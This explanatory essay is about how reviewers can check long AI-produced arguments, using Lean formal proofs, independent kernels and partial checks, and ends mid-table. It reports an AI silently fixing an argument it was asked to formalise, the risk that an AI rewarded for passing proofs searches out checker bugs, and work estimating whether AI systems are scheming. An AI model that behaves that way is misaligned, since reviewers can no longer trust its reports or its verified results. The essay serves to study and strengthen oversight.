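Mathematicians can use a program to check an entire argument without learning its concepts. In a formal proof, every step is explicit enough for a program to test it against fixed rules. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory test the steps by hand, but that there are far too many.

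Few people asked for formal proofs in the past because writing one took so long. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So a reviewer who receives a long mathematical argument from an AI can now reasonably ask for a formal version.

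### How a proof assistant works

People and AI systems write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. The author supplies the definitions, the statements and their proofs. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that each inference and each step of a calculation must follow from earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. Authors can build on Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

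The kernel is the small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. The rest of Lean helps people find and write proofs, and it can be as complicated as its developers like because the kernel checks everything it produces. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, recommends this design for AI because a small trusted program checks proofs that nobody needs to trust. The kernel checks a step the same way whether its author understood it or guessed it.

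Most Lean proofs use three axioms on top of the built-in rules. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to use an object of some kind once at least one has been shown to exist. The third makes things equal when a definition groups them together, the way we treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

### Euler values in Lean

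Suppose the AI that coined "Euler value" has to write its argument in Lean. It can define an Euler value as any number of the form n² + n + 41, and the kernel will accept the definition. But the kernel will reject any proof that every Euler value is prime, because the claim is false at n = 40. The AI can still prove that the value is prime whenever n is less than 40, by having Lean check all forty cases.

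Anyone who later uses the narrower theorem has to prove that their n is less than 40. If the argument uses the theorem at n = 40, no such proof exists, and Lean reports an error at that line. The reviewer no longer has to search the argument for places where it leaves the tested range.

The kernel would also stop the argument's other mistakes. To infer that a prime above 40 is an Euler value, the AI would need a theorem that all such primes are Euler values, and 59 is a counterexample. It also couldn't infer that 53 + 61 is prime without proving that 114 is prime, which is false. The AI could still declare "every Euler value is prime" as an axiom and then prove that 1,681 is prime, but the list of axioms would include it.

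A reviewer can skip the definitions of concepts that appear in a formal proof but not in its conclusion. An explicit definition is a conservative extension, so anything it helps prove in the old vocabulary could be proved without it, and the kernel has checked every step that uses it. If the conclusion is an ordinary statement about primes, the reviewer never needs to know what "Euler value" means, even if the proof uses the term ten thousand times.

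Some Lean concepts, however, are more than abbreviations. An author can introduce a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, zero is a whole number, and adding one to a whole number gives another. Careless rules could allow a contradiction like Russell's, so the kernel checks that each new list meets conditions that exclude the dangerous ones. Hales explains that Lean's logic, a form of type theory, makes Russell's collection a syntax error. He also cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a version of this logic into standard set theory, with some added assumptions about very large sets. A mathematician who trusts that set theory has little reason to worry about the logic.

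### A proof its checkers did not fully understand

The first well-known case of people verifying a proof in Lean without fully understanding it began with Peter Scholze's doubts about a proof he had written. Scholze, who also disputes Mochizuki's proof, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that his own proof had many interacting parts, and that it was hard to know how much changing one affected another. He finished writing it down in November 2019. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, whether anyone could type the proof into it.

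This became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A team under Johan Commelin, now a member of Project LANA, verified the proof with only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team also simplified it, doing both "without fully understanding the proof". That is possible because Lean shows at each point what the author has established and what still needs proof, so someone can work on one small goal without having the whole argument in mind.

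Commelin's team still had to learn a lot, because people wrote the definitions and the code. An AI can now write the code, and in November 2026 reviewers certified a proof after reading almost none of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

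Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks without mastering all its mathematics, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports him saying that he could not have produced anything readable and that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The next day, the maintainers of Lean's library and tools certified that the statement and the proof were both correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

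A second proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was readable but much harder to check than Alpöge's proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, the colleague who had posted it added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes both events.

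The certification answered four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

**Is the statement correct?** The statement check confirms that the theorem in the code is the one people meant. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line: if zeta is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The line excludes 1 because zeta is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the line. It was also public by March 2025, when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

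**Does the code compile?** To compile the library, Lean has to process every file without an error, which can be difficult with code on this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer soon ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, which he did on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library, and all obtained the same proof file. Compiling rules out text that merely looks like a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the build can succeed without checking that theorem.

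**Does the code prove that statement?** The final line of a library can look right but mean something else if one of the other 17 million lines has changed a definition it depends on. Members of the community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that this statement and the definitions behind it matched Alpöge's theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the file stating the hypothesis and four related theorems brings in 51,692 items from Mathlib and Lean, whereas the exported proof has 1,468,418, so the reader has much less to check. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one and that the theorems depended only on the three usual axioms.

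**Do independent kernels accept the proof?** Lean can export a proof as plain data, so no code hidden in the library can interfere with the checker. The exported file was 62 gigabytes. Several kernels, written by different authors in different programming languages, then checked it from the beginning. One, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. A bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the kernels have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

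Kempe's argument would have failed these checks because he would have had to prove that the second colour swap still works after the first, and the kernel would have rejected every attempt. The checks also catch the omission of a step that nobody thought to list, because a proof with a missing step does not compile.

Other mathematicians can now use the result without understanding why it is true. For example, Stanley Skewes had to assume the Riemann hypothesis when he gave his enormous upper bound for the first point at which π(x) exceeds li(x), and that assumption is now a theorem.

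### Bugs in the checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 3, for example, it gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, made with the help of AI. The disproof was false, even though it had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it.

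Because of a bug, the kernel skipped part of its test for certain new kinds of object whose building rules refer to other kinds. Someone could use this to prove a contradiction, and from that derive a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Frege's Basic Law V had also let in objects that it should have excluded, but his logic was itself inconsistent, whereas here the logic was fine and the program did not fully enforce it.

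The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, so it should have rejected the false proof. But older versions of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Someone who ran both programs, with an outdated copy of nanoda, would have seen both accept that proof.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day. Nanoda's developers had already fixed its bug, and Lean's release notes (2026) advised people who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too. Later notes from Lean list further kernel bugs, some of which only an outside checker would have caught.

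Bugs also turn up outside the kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct by exploiting a bug in a function that splits text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that the bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1 and a patch was ready. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, which is one reason to want more than a clean compilation.

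How worrying this is depends on where a false proof comes from. Two checkers with unrelated bugs are very unlikely to accept the same honest mistake. They give less protection against someone who searches for a bug in each and builds a proof that exploits both, as Kumar did. An AI whose training rewards any proof that passes may carry out the same search without anyone intending it.

Adding checkers makes the search harder, and adding one that has been proved correct makes it much harder. The reviewer still has to trust the hardware, the software that turned the checker into a running program, and set theory. Those are much easier to trust than 17 million lines of an AI's reasoning, and many other people depend on them too.

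### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Buzzard gives a line of Lean that seems to express Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

The author would soon notice this slip, because a false statement has no proof and every attempt would fail. An error that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the line required a, b and c to be prime. If c is 2, aⁿ + bⁿ is larger than cⁿ. Otherwise c is odd, so one of a and b must be 2, and c is at least 2 more than the other, which makes cⁿ larger than aⁿ + bⁿ. This short proof would compile, and the author could name the result "FermatsLastTheorem". A successful proof is therefore good evidence against errors that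 make a statement false, but no evidence against errors that make it too easy.

An author can also make a theorem easy by assuming the hard part. PostQuantum examined six Lean theorems behind claims by the company AIX about the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Four of the theorems had explicit premises, which would have had to contain the mathematics needed to solve the prize problems. Lean's kernel accepts a theorem of the form "if P, then P", and the theorem's list of axioms looks perfect because it leaves out ordinary premises.

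Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but covers less than a reader expects. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought it did.

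The dispute over Navier–Stokes is harder to settle because the official statement differs from the question many experts had in mind. Charles Fefferman's 2000 prize description offers four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the equations never break down in the setting described, and proving C or D would show that they can. C allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. In OpenAI's solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

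Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid could do this with no force acting on it. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*) that the prize problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a very contrived force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method, replies that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one makes complete sense.

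Nobody in this dispute doubts the formal proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people checked the proof with programs they had built themselves, and it passed. Torres reports that on 20 November Terence Tao described a new AI-assisted proof of the version without a force as readable but incomplete.

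The prize problem could have excluded the force, but a loophole is hard to see until someone exploits it, and AI systems are good at finding loopholes. A reviewer can reduce this risk by settling the exact statement before the AI begins work and asking several experts for the least interesting way to satisfy it.

### The paper next to the code

Reviewers often receive a formal proof together with a readable paper, and may assume the kernel has checked both. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's code and paper do not correspond. They begin with a much smaller example, a false proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the supposed factorisation gives −1.

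They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It returned code that compiled because it had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. Anyone who took the code as a check of the original argument would have approved a false proof.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and it uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say only that nobody has checked the paper's version in Lean, not that it is wrong. The difference does not affect the main theorem, but it would matter to a mathematician who took the stronger lemma from the paper and used it elsewhere, believing that a program had verified it.

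Likewise, if an AI explains its proof in terms of an attractive new concept, but the code reaches the theorem by another route, a reviewer learns nothing about the concept from the kernel's approval. Alpöge avoided this problem by not writing a paper. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that people now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have explained it properly, so others may write their papers much later.

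### Conclusions that need new vocabulary

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already had every definition in it. Many other theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a prize problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A reviewer would have to understand the relevant definitions in those lines just to know what someone had proved.

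This difficulty arises in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The theorem is that each of these groups belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, including the definitions of the exceptions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the exceptions carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for some errors, because if a definition left out one of the 26, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition accidentally let in every group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still compile.

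Reviewers can use operational tests on definitions like these. The smallest exceptional group has 7,920 elements, for instance, so they could have Lean confirm that the group in the code has that many. Definitions that passed could still be wrong in cases nobody tested, but reviewers would have only a few thousand lines to doubt. Experts could also read those lines, though that would be a large job.

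When an AI's own concept appears in the conclusion of a formal proof, the reviewer still has to learn the concept. The kernel might confirm that every number of some kind is a "balanced Euler value", but the reviewer would not know what that meant without the definition of "balanced". It is often worth asking the AI for a consequence that can be stated in Mathlib's vocabulary, since a useful concept will usually have one.

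Some conclusions have no such translation. "White can force a win from this position" can be a theorem because chess has exact rules, even if the proof is too long to find, but "This treatment will help patients" cannot be one. Someone could write a mathematical model of a patient, define recovery within it, and have the kernel check a proof that the treatment leads to recovery, but the theorem would be about the model. Finding out whether patients behave like the model requires studying patients.

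## Checks where no formal proof is available

A proof checker cannot settle claims about patients, hospitals or the behaviour of future AI systems, so reviewers of arguments about them can only use partial checks. An invented example from health policy shows how such checks work.

Suppose an AI studies a country's hospitals and calls some of them "brittle". The reviewers never learn the theory behind the word, but they test the AI's forecast that waiting times at brittle hospitals will jump when a few nurses leave. The forecast is right at 50 hospitals, all with fewer than 300 beds. The AI then argues in 1,000 steps, 40 of which use the concept, that merging small hospitals in pairs would shorten waits.

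### Reading every step with AI help

The obvious check is to read each step and ask whether it follows. AI reviewers can do this with little human effort, and researchers test these reviewers on texts with known errors.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to hard problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts established which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others. On 191 flawed solutions to difficult science questions, the best model identified the first error 69.1% of the time. A model that also had a correct solution for comparison identified it 78.5% of the time.

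Flaws in an argument were much harder to explain when the argument reached the right verdict. The best model explained what was wrong with an argument about a computer program in 76.8% of cases when the verdict was wrong, but in only 40.1% when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. The task with right verdicts may be partly ambiguous, since the human experts scored only 26.4% on it.

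Those models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. In a newer test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' assurance that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be others. AI reviewers may therefore be weakest at noticing that a step is missing, as one was in Kempe's proof.

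*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and also counted false alarms, which Litvak did not. The best systems found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. The judges rejected far more of the objections to the mathematics, 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics cannot easily tell which of these objections to ignore.

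Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes *MathErrataBench*, a test that mostly uses mistakes mathematicians corrected in later versions of their own papers. Of the test's 717 issues, 224 are claims that go beyond the paper's evidence. Others are lemmas applied where their conditions don't hold, which is like using a concept outside the range where it was tested.

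How an AI checks a proof also affects how many errors it catches. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of ten invalid proofs. An AI that had to justify every step separately, and trace the outside results it relied on, caught all ten, but it also failed to verify three valid proofs. The paper warns that models are easier to fool in new areas of mathematics, where they lack background knowledge. Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations. Given detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics, whose literature the models seem to know less well. AI checkers would therefore probably have lower success rates than all of these on an argument built on a new concept.

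### Checking a random sample

Human experts who cannot read all 1,000 steps might check some at random. If exactly one step is wrong and they check 100, the wrong one will be among them 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, they would have to check 950. These figures assume they recognise the error when they see it. A reviewer who recognises 70% of errors would find it 7% of the time by checking 100 steps, and 70% of the time by checking all 1,000.

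Checking a sample of steps works well when errors are common. If 30 of an argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that the argument doesn't have many, but very little evidence that it has none.

Reviewers can do better than random selection by checking the steps they think are most likely to contain errors. If they think half the risk of error lies in the forty steps that use "brittle", checking those steps covers that half and takes 4% of the work of checking every step.

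### Proofs in which one flaw spreads everywhere

Computer scientists can use random checks to catch even a single flaw in a proof. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the author writes the proof in a longer, highly redundant form, so that one wrong step causes errors in almost all of the text.

To see how a flaw can spread, suppose an argument has three steps, each with an error score that is 0 if the step obeys the rules. If the scores are 0, 0 and 2, only the third step is wrong. Exactly one formula of the form ax² + bx + c gives these scores at x = 1, 2 and 3, namely (x − 1)(x − 2). It gives 6, 12 and 20 at x = 4, 5 and 6, and never returns to 0. If all three steps had been right, the formula would have given 0 everywhere. A reviewer can therefore check any one of the later values to learn whether the argument contains an error.

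With 1,000 steps, the formula needs powers of x up to 999, so it is either 0 everywhere or 0 in at most 999 places. If the author extends the list of scores to a million entries, one wrong step makes at least 999,001 of them nonzero. A reviewer who checks a single random entry then has a 99.9% chance of noticing the error.

A dishonest author could write a million zeros, so the full method adds further random checks that tie the entries to the proof. Several computer scientists proved in 1992 that this can work for any formal proof. However long the proof is, a checker that reads a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols will catch an attempt to prove something false at least half the time. Repeating the check raises the chance of catching it.

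The method needs a formal statement and formal steps because a program has to calculate the error scores. No fixed rule determines whether results from hospitals with 250 beds carry over to hospitals with 500. Someone could add the claim that they do as an axiom, but then the step would get an error score of 0 whether or not the claim was true.

### Testing the concept where the argument uses it

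The reviewers tested "brittle" on 50 hospitals before they had seen the argument. Once they have the argument, they can base further tests on it. For each of the forty steps that use the concept, someone notes the kind of hospital involved and the inference drawn. The reviewers then test that inference on hospitals of that kind.

Making the list may be enough to expose a problem. Suppose one step applies "brittle" to merged hospitals with 500 beds, when no tested hospital had more than 300. Suppose another infers that hiring nurses would shorten waits at a brittle hospital. That inference is untested, because the tests covered only what happens when nurses leave, and hiring more might not help if the hospital is also short of operating theatres. For Euler values, the same procedure would have led the reviewers directly to n = 40.

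The list can be incomplete. A step may depend on the concept without mentioning it, by citing an earlier result that used it, and an AI asked to compile the list may leave such steps out. Also, no number of tests can confirm a step that must hold "for every x", as the comparison of π(x) with li(x) showed. Other tests are possible but dangerous, such as giving a powerful AI control of a power grid to see whether it would abuse that control. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that researchers usually learn by trying something and observing the outcome, but that AI safety may offer few tasks where this is safe.

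Reviewers can also require the AI to attach a range condition to every step, such as "for hospitals with fewer than 300 beds". A program can then check whether later steps use each result only in cases that meet its condition, even without a definition of "brittle". This is a rough substitute for Lean's requirement of a proof that n is less than 40, and it takes little work beyond writing the conditions.

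Without a proof checker such as Lean, nothing forces the AI to state the right condition. It may claim a wider range than the evidence supports, or leave out a factor that nobody knew mattered, as when physicists before Einstein measured an object's length without accounting for its speed.

### Rewriting a step without the concept

Suppose step 612 of the hospital argument is, "Merging two brittle hospitals produces one that is not brittle." The reviewers can ask the AI to restate this without the word "brittle". It might answer, "If two hospitals would each have much longer waits after losing five nurses, a single hospital with both their staffs would not." A hospital manager can judge that sentence without training in the theory. The manager might object that it depends on whether nurses from one site can fill in at the other, which is hard if the buildings are 40 kilometres apart.

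Rewriting an argument without the word exposes any inference hidden in the word, like the one from nationality to cruelty in "Boche". This helps reviewers catch bad inferences that the word permits and follow steps they otherwise could not.

It is hard to tell whether the new sentence means the same as the old one. Scholze and Stix restated Mochizuki's argument in simpler terms, and mathematicians still disagree about whether it is the same argument. An AI may also repair a step while translating it, as ChatGPT did when it corrected a wrong factorisation without saying so. The reviewers can partly guard against this by applying both versions to the same hospitals and comparing the answers, with the AI recording its answers for the original version before it writes the new one.

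Rewriting all forty steps would take too long, and some may have no short version in ordinary words. If the AI cannot restate a step the conclusion depends on, the reviewers at least know where they are trusting the concept and can focus their tests there.

### Predictions from halfway through

Some of the intermediate conclusions in a long argument are about things people can observe. Suppose the first 300 steps lead to the conclusion that nurses at brittle hospitals work more overtime in the month after a colleague leaves. Reviewers could check this against payroll records. If it is false, at least one of those steps or premises is wrong, and the reviewers have found this out without following any of the reasoning.

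A success is less informative, because flawed reasoning can also lead to a correct prediction. Suppose the reviewers think the first 300 steps are 60% likely to be sound, and that overtime had a 50% chance of rising even if they are not. When the prediction comes true, the probability that the steps are sound rises only to 75%. If flawed reasoning had only a 5% chance of giving a correct prediction, it would rise to 97%. The reviewers should therefore look for intermediate conclusions that would be surprising if the argument were wrong. Predicting a number is often a better test than predicting a direction, but even a nearly correct number can rest on a mistake. Laplace's 1816 calculation came within 3% of the measured speed of sound while relying on a faulty experiment.

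With a prediction every hundred steps, the reviewers could also narrow down where an error lies. If the predictions after 100 and 200 steps succeed and the one after 300 fails, they would first look between steps 201 and 300. But the error may be earlier if one of the first two predictions succeeded by luck. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI checkers that read an argument in order. The first passage they reject may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible.

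None of this tests the steps after the last prediction. In the hospital argument, those steps include the move from existing hospitals to merged ones, which is probably the most doubtful.

### A second route to the same conclusion

Reviewers can look for a different argument that reaches the same conclusion without the concept, rather than examining the original one. In the hospital example, they could compare waiting times before and after mergers in other countries. The classic example of this approach is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for the reality of molecules.

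In 1900 several eminent scientists still regarded molecules as a useful fiction. If molecules are real, there must be a definite number of them in a given quantity of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. Perrin called this Avogadro's number and measured it in several ways.

In one experiment, Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water. Collisions with water molecules keep the grains from all settling at the bottom, so they thin out with height, much as the atmosphere does. He worked out the weight of a grain, counted the grains at different heights under a microscope, and calculated Avogadro's number from how sharply their numbers fell with height. Another method relied on radioactivity instead of grains in water. Radium emits particles that become helium atoms, so physicists could count the particles, measure the helium they produced, and work out how many atoms the helium contained.

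By 1913 Perrin could list thirteen values for Avogadro's number, obtained from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases and the blue of the sky. They ranged from 6.0 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^23, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10^23. Any one of the methods could have been wrong, but a single mistake is unlikely to have distorted all of them in the same way. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading sceptic, had accepted atoms by 1909, citing Perrin's experiments as one reason.

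Every calculation assumed that molecules exist, so the methods were not independent in that respect, but the assumption did not determine the number. If molecules did not exist, there would have been no reason for the results to agree even to within a factor of a thousand.

Three of the results from suspended grains in Perrin's list were 6.83, 6.88 and 6.9. They agree to about 1%, but all are at least 13% too high, probably because they shared an error. Someone who had seen only those three would have been very confident in a wrong figure. The wider scatter of the full list gave a fairer idea of the uncertainty.

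Programmers who write automatic tests for AI meet the same problem. *K2-Horizon* reports building thousands of science tasks, each with a reference answer and a program to mark submissions. When the answer and the marking program came from the same derivation, they could contain the same mistake, and the program then accepted the wrong answer and rejected every right one. The two may no longer share any code for the derivation, and a third check now puts the answer back into the original problem.

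A second derivation of the hospital argument should therefore come from people or AI systems that have not seen the first, and should use different data. It could succeed even if reviewers can't follow any of the original, and even if the original leaves out how the AI really reached its answer. But it supports the conclusion, not the original argument, so it doesn't justify reusing step 612 elsewhere. It can take as much work as the first derivation, and may be impossible if the AI needed the new concept to solve the problem.

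### When the research itself is hard to judge

Each of these checks misses something, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that combining several is enough in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. A common plan is to have AI systems do more and more of this research, so that each generation helps to show that the next is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming.

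Much of the work consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much more capable one. People have made bad judgments of this kind throughout the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's relativity changed their minds. Physicists could wait for that correction, but if people deploy a dangerous AI because of an overoptimistic assessment, they may not get a chance to correct it.

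Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than those in human work. If developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that survive will be the ones people fail to notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And its arguments may come to depend on concepts foreign to human thought, or on rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read. Human reviewers then cannot evaluate the argument at all. The hospital reviewers had the same problem, but with much less at stake.

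The paper also discusses how to combine evidence, which can go wrong even when every piece of research is sound. Its example is ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI is not scheming, but all rest on one theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a reader begins with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten papers, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case none of the papers is evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 5% unless they also made the theory more credible.

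Dividing the assessment into smaller questions, as debate does, may not remove either difficulty. Some of these questions will still need the same kind of judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing method satisfactorily recombines answers whose uncertainties are related.

### Whether partial checks add up

The share of flaws that escape a set of checks depends on how much the checks have in common. If three checks each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of flaws escape all three, but if they all miss the same flaws, 30% escape.

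AI reviewers seem to have a lot in common. If the eleven systems listed by Litvak had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all. In fact seven in 100 did. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among AI judges that decide which of two answers is better. They use the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

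where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, a hundred would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average is known and does not predict how often a majority will be right, but it does show how quickly extra judges stop adding information.

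More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time on one set of questions, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

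Ten AI reviewers reading the same argument provide far fewer than ten independent checks. The checks in the hospital example have less in common, because payroll records do not have an AI's blind spots and a study of foreign mergers does not depend on whether "brittle" is a good concept. Variety also helps among AI judges. Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker models to six leading ones. Partial checks add up when they fail for different reasons, but only until an assumption they all share becomes the main source of doubt.

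Giving each AI-written paper less weight does not prevent false confidence when the papers share a theory that may be false. In the online discussion of a summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader argues that people will know AI-written research contains hidden errors and will discount it, so the main harm will be slow progress rather than false confidence. This is plausible, since sensible people treat any unreliable source this way. But a reader who counts each result as only 1.1 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is scheming would still put the probability of scheming below 0.01% after a hundred papers. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, the probability should be about 5%. Readers have to limit the total weight they give to related papers, which requires knowing which papers are related.

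People may not know when they are using a concept outside the conditions in which it was tested. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks estimated how likely mortgages were to default together, but they used data from a period when house prices had only risen. The models were reasonable within that period, and more careful calculation with the same data would not have revealed the danger.

Some replies are more hopeful. A reader who tests machines such as vehicles and robots notes that engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered, which replaces part of a vague judgment with a number. The reader concedes that this does not solve the problem of related evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating. That seems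 right for a single experiment whose result others can repeat, but it is less reassuring for a long argument from hundreds of experiments to a claim about a system that nobody has yet deployed.

The hospital reviewers have no such excuse for relying on argument alone. They could merge two pairs of hospitals, measure the waits for a year, and reverse the mergers if things got worse. Where such a trial is impossible, they have to choose among the partial checks:

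| Gap | Check | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step is wrong | AI review of every step | From under a cent to about $50 per paper in Litvak's test, plus time to judge the objections | Missing steps, and errors that all the reviewers overlook |
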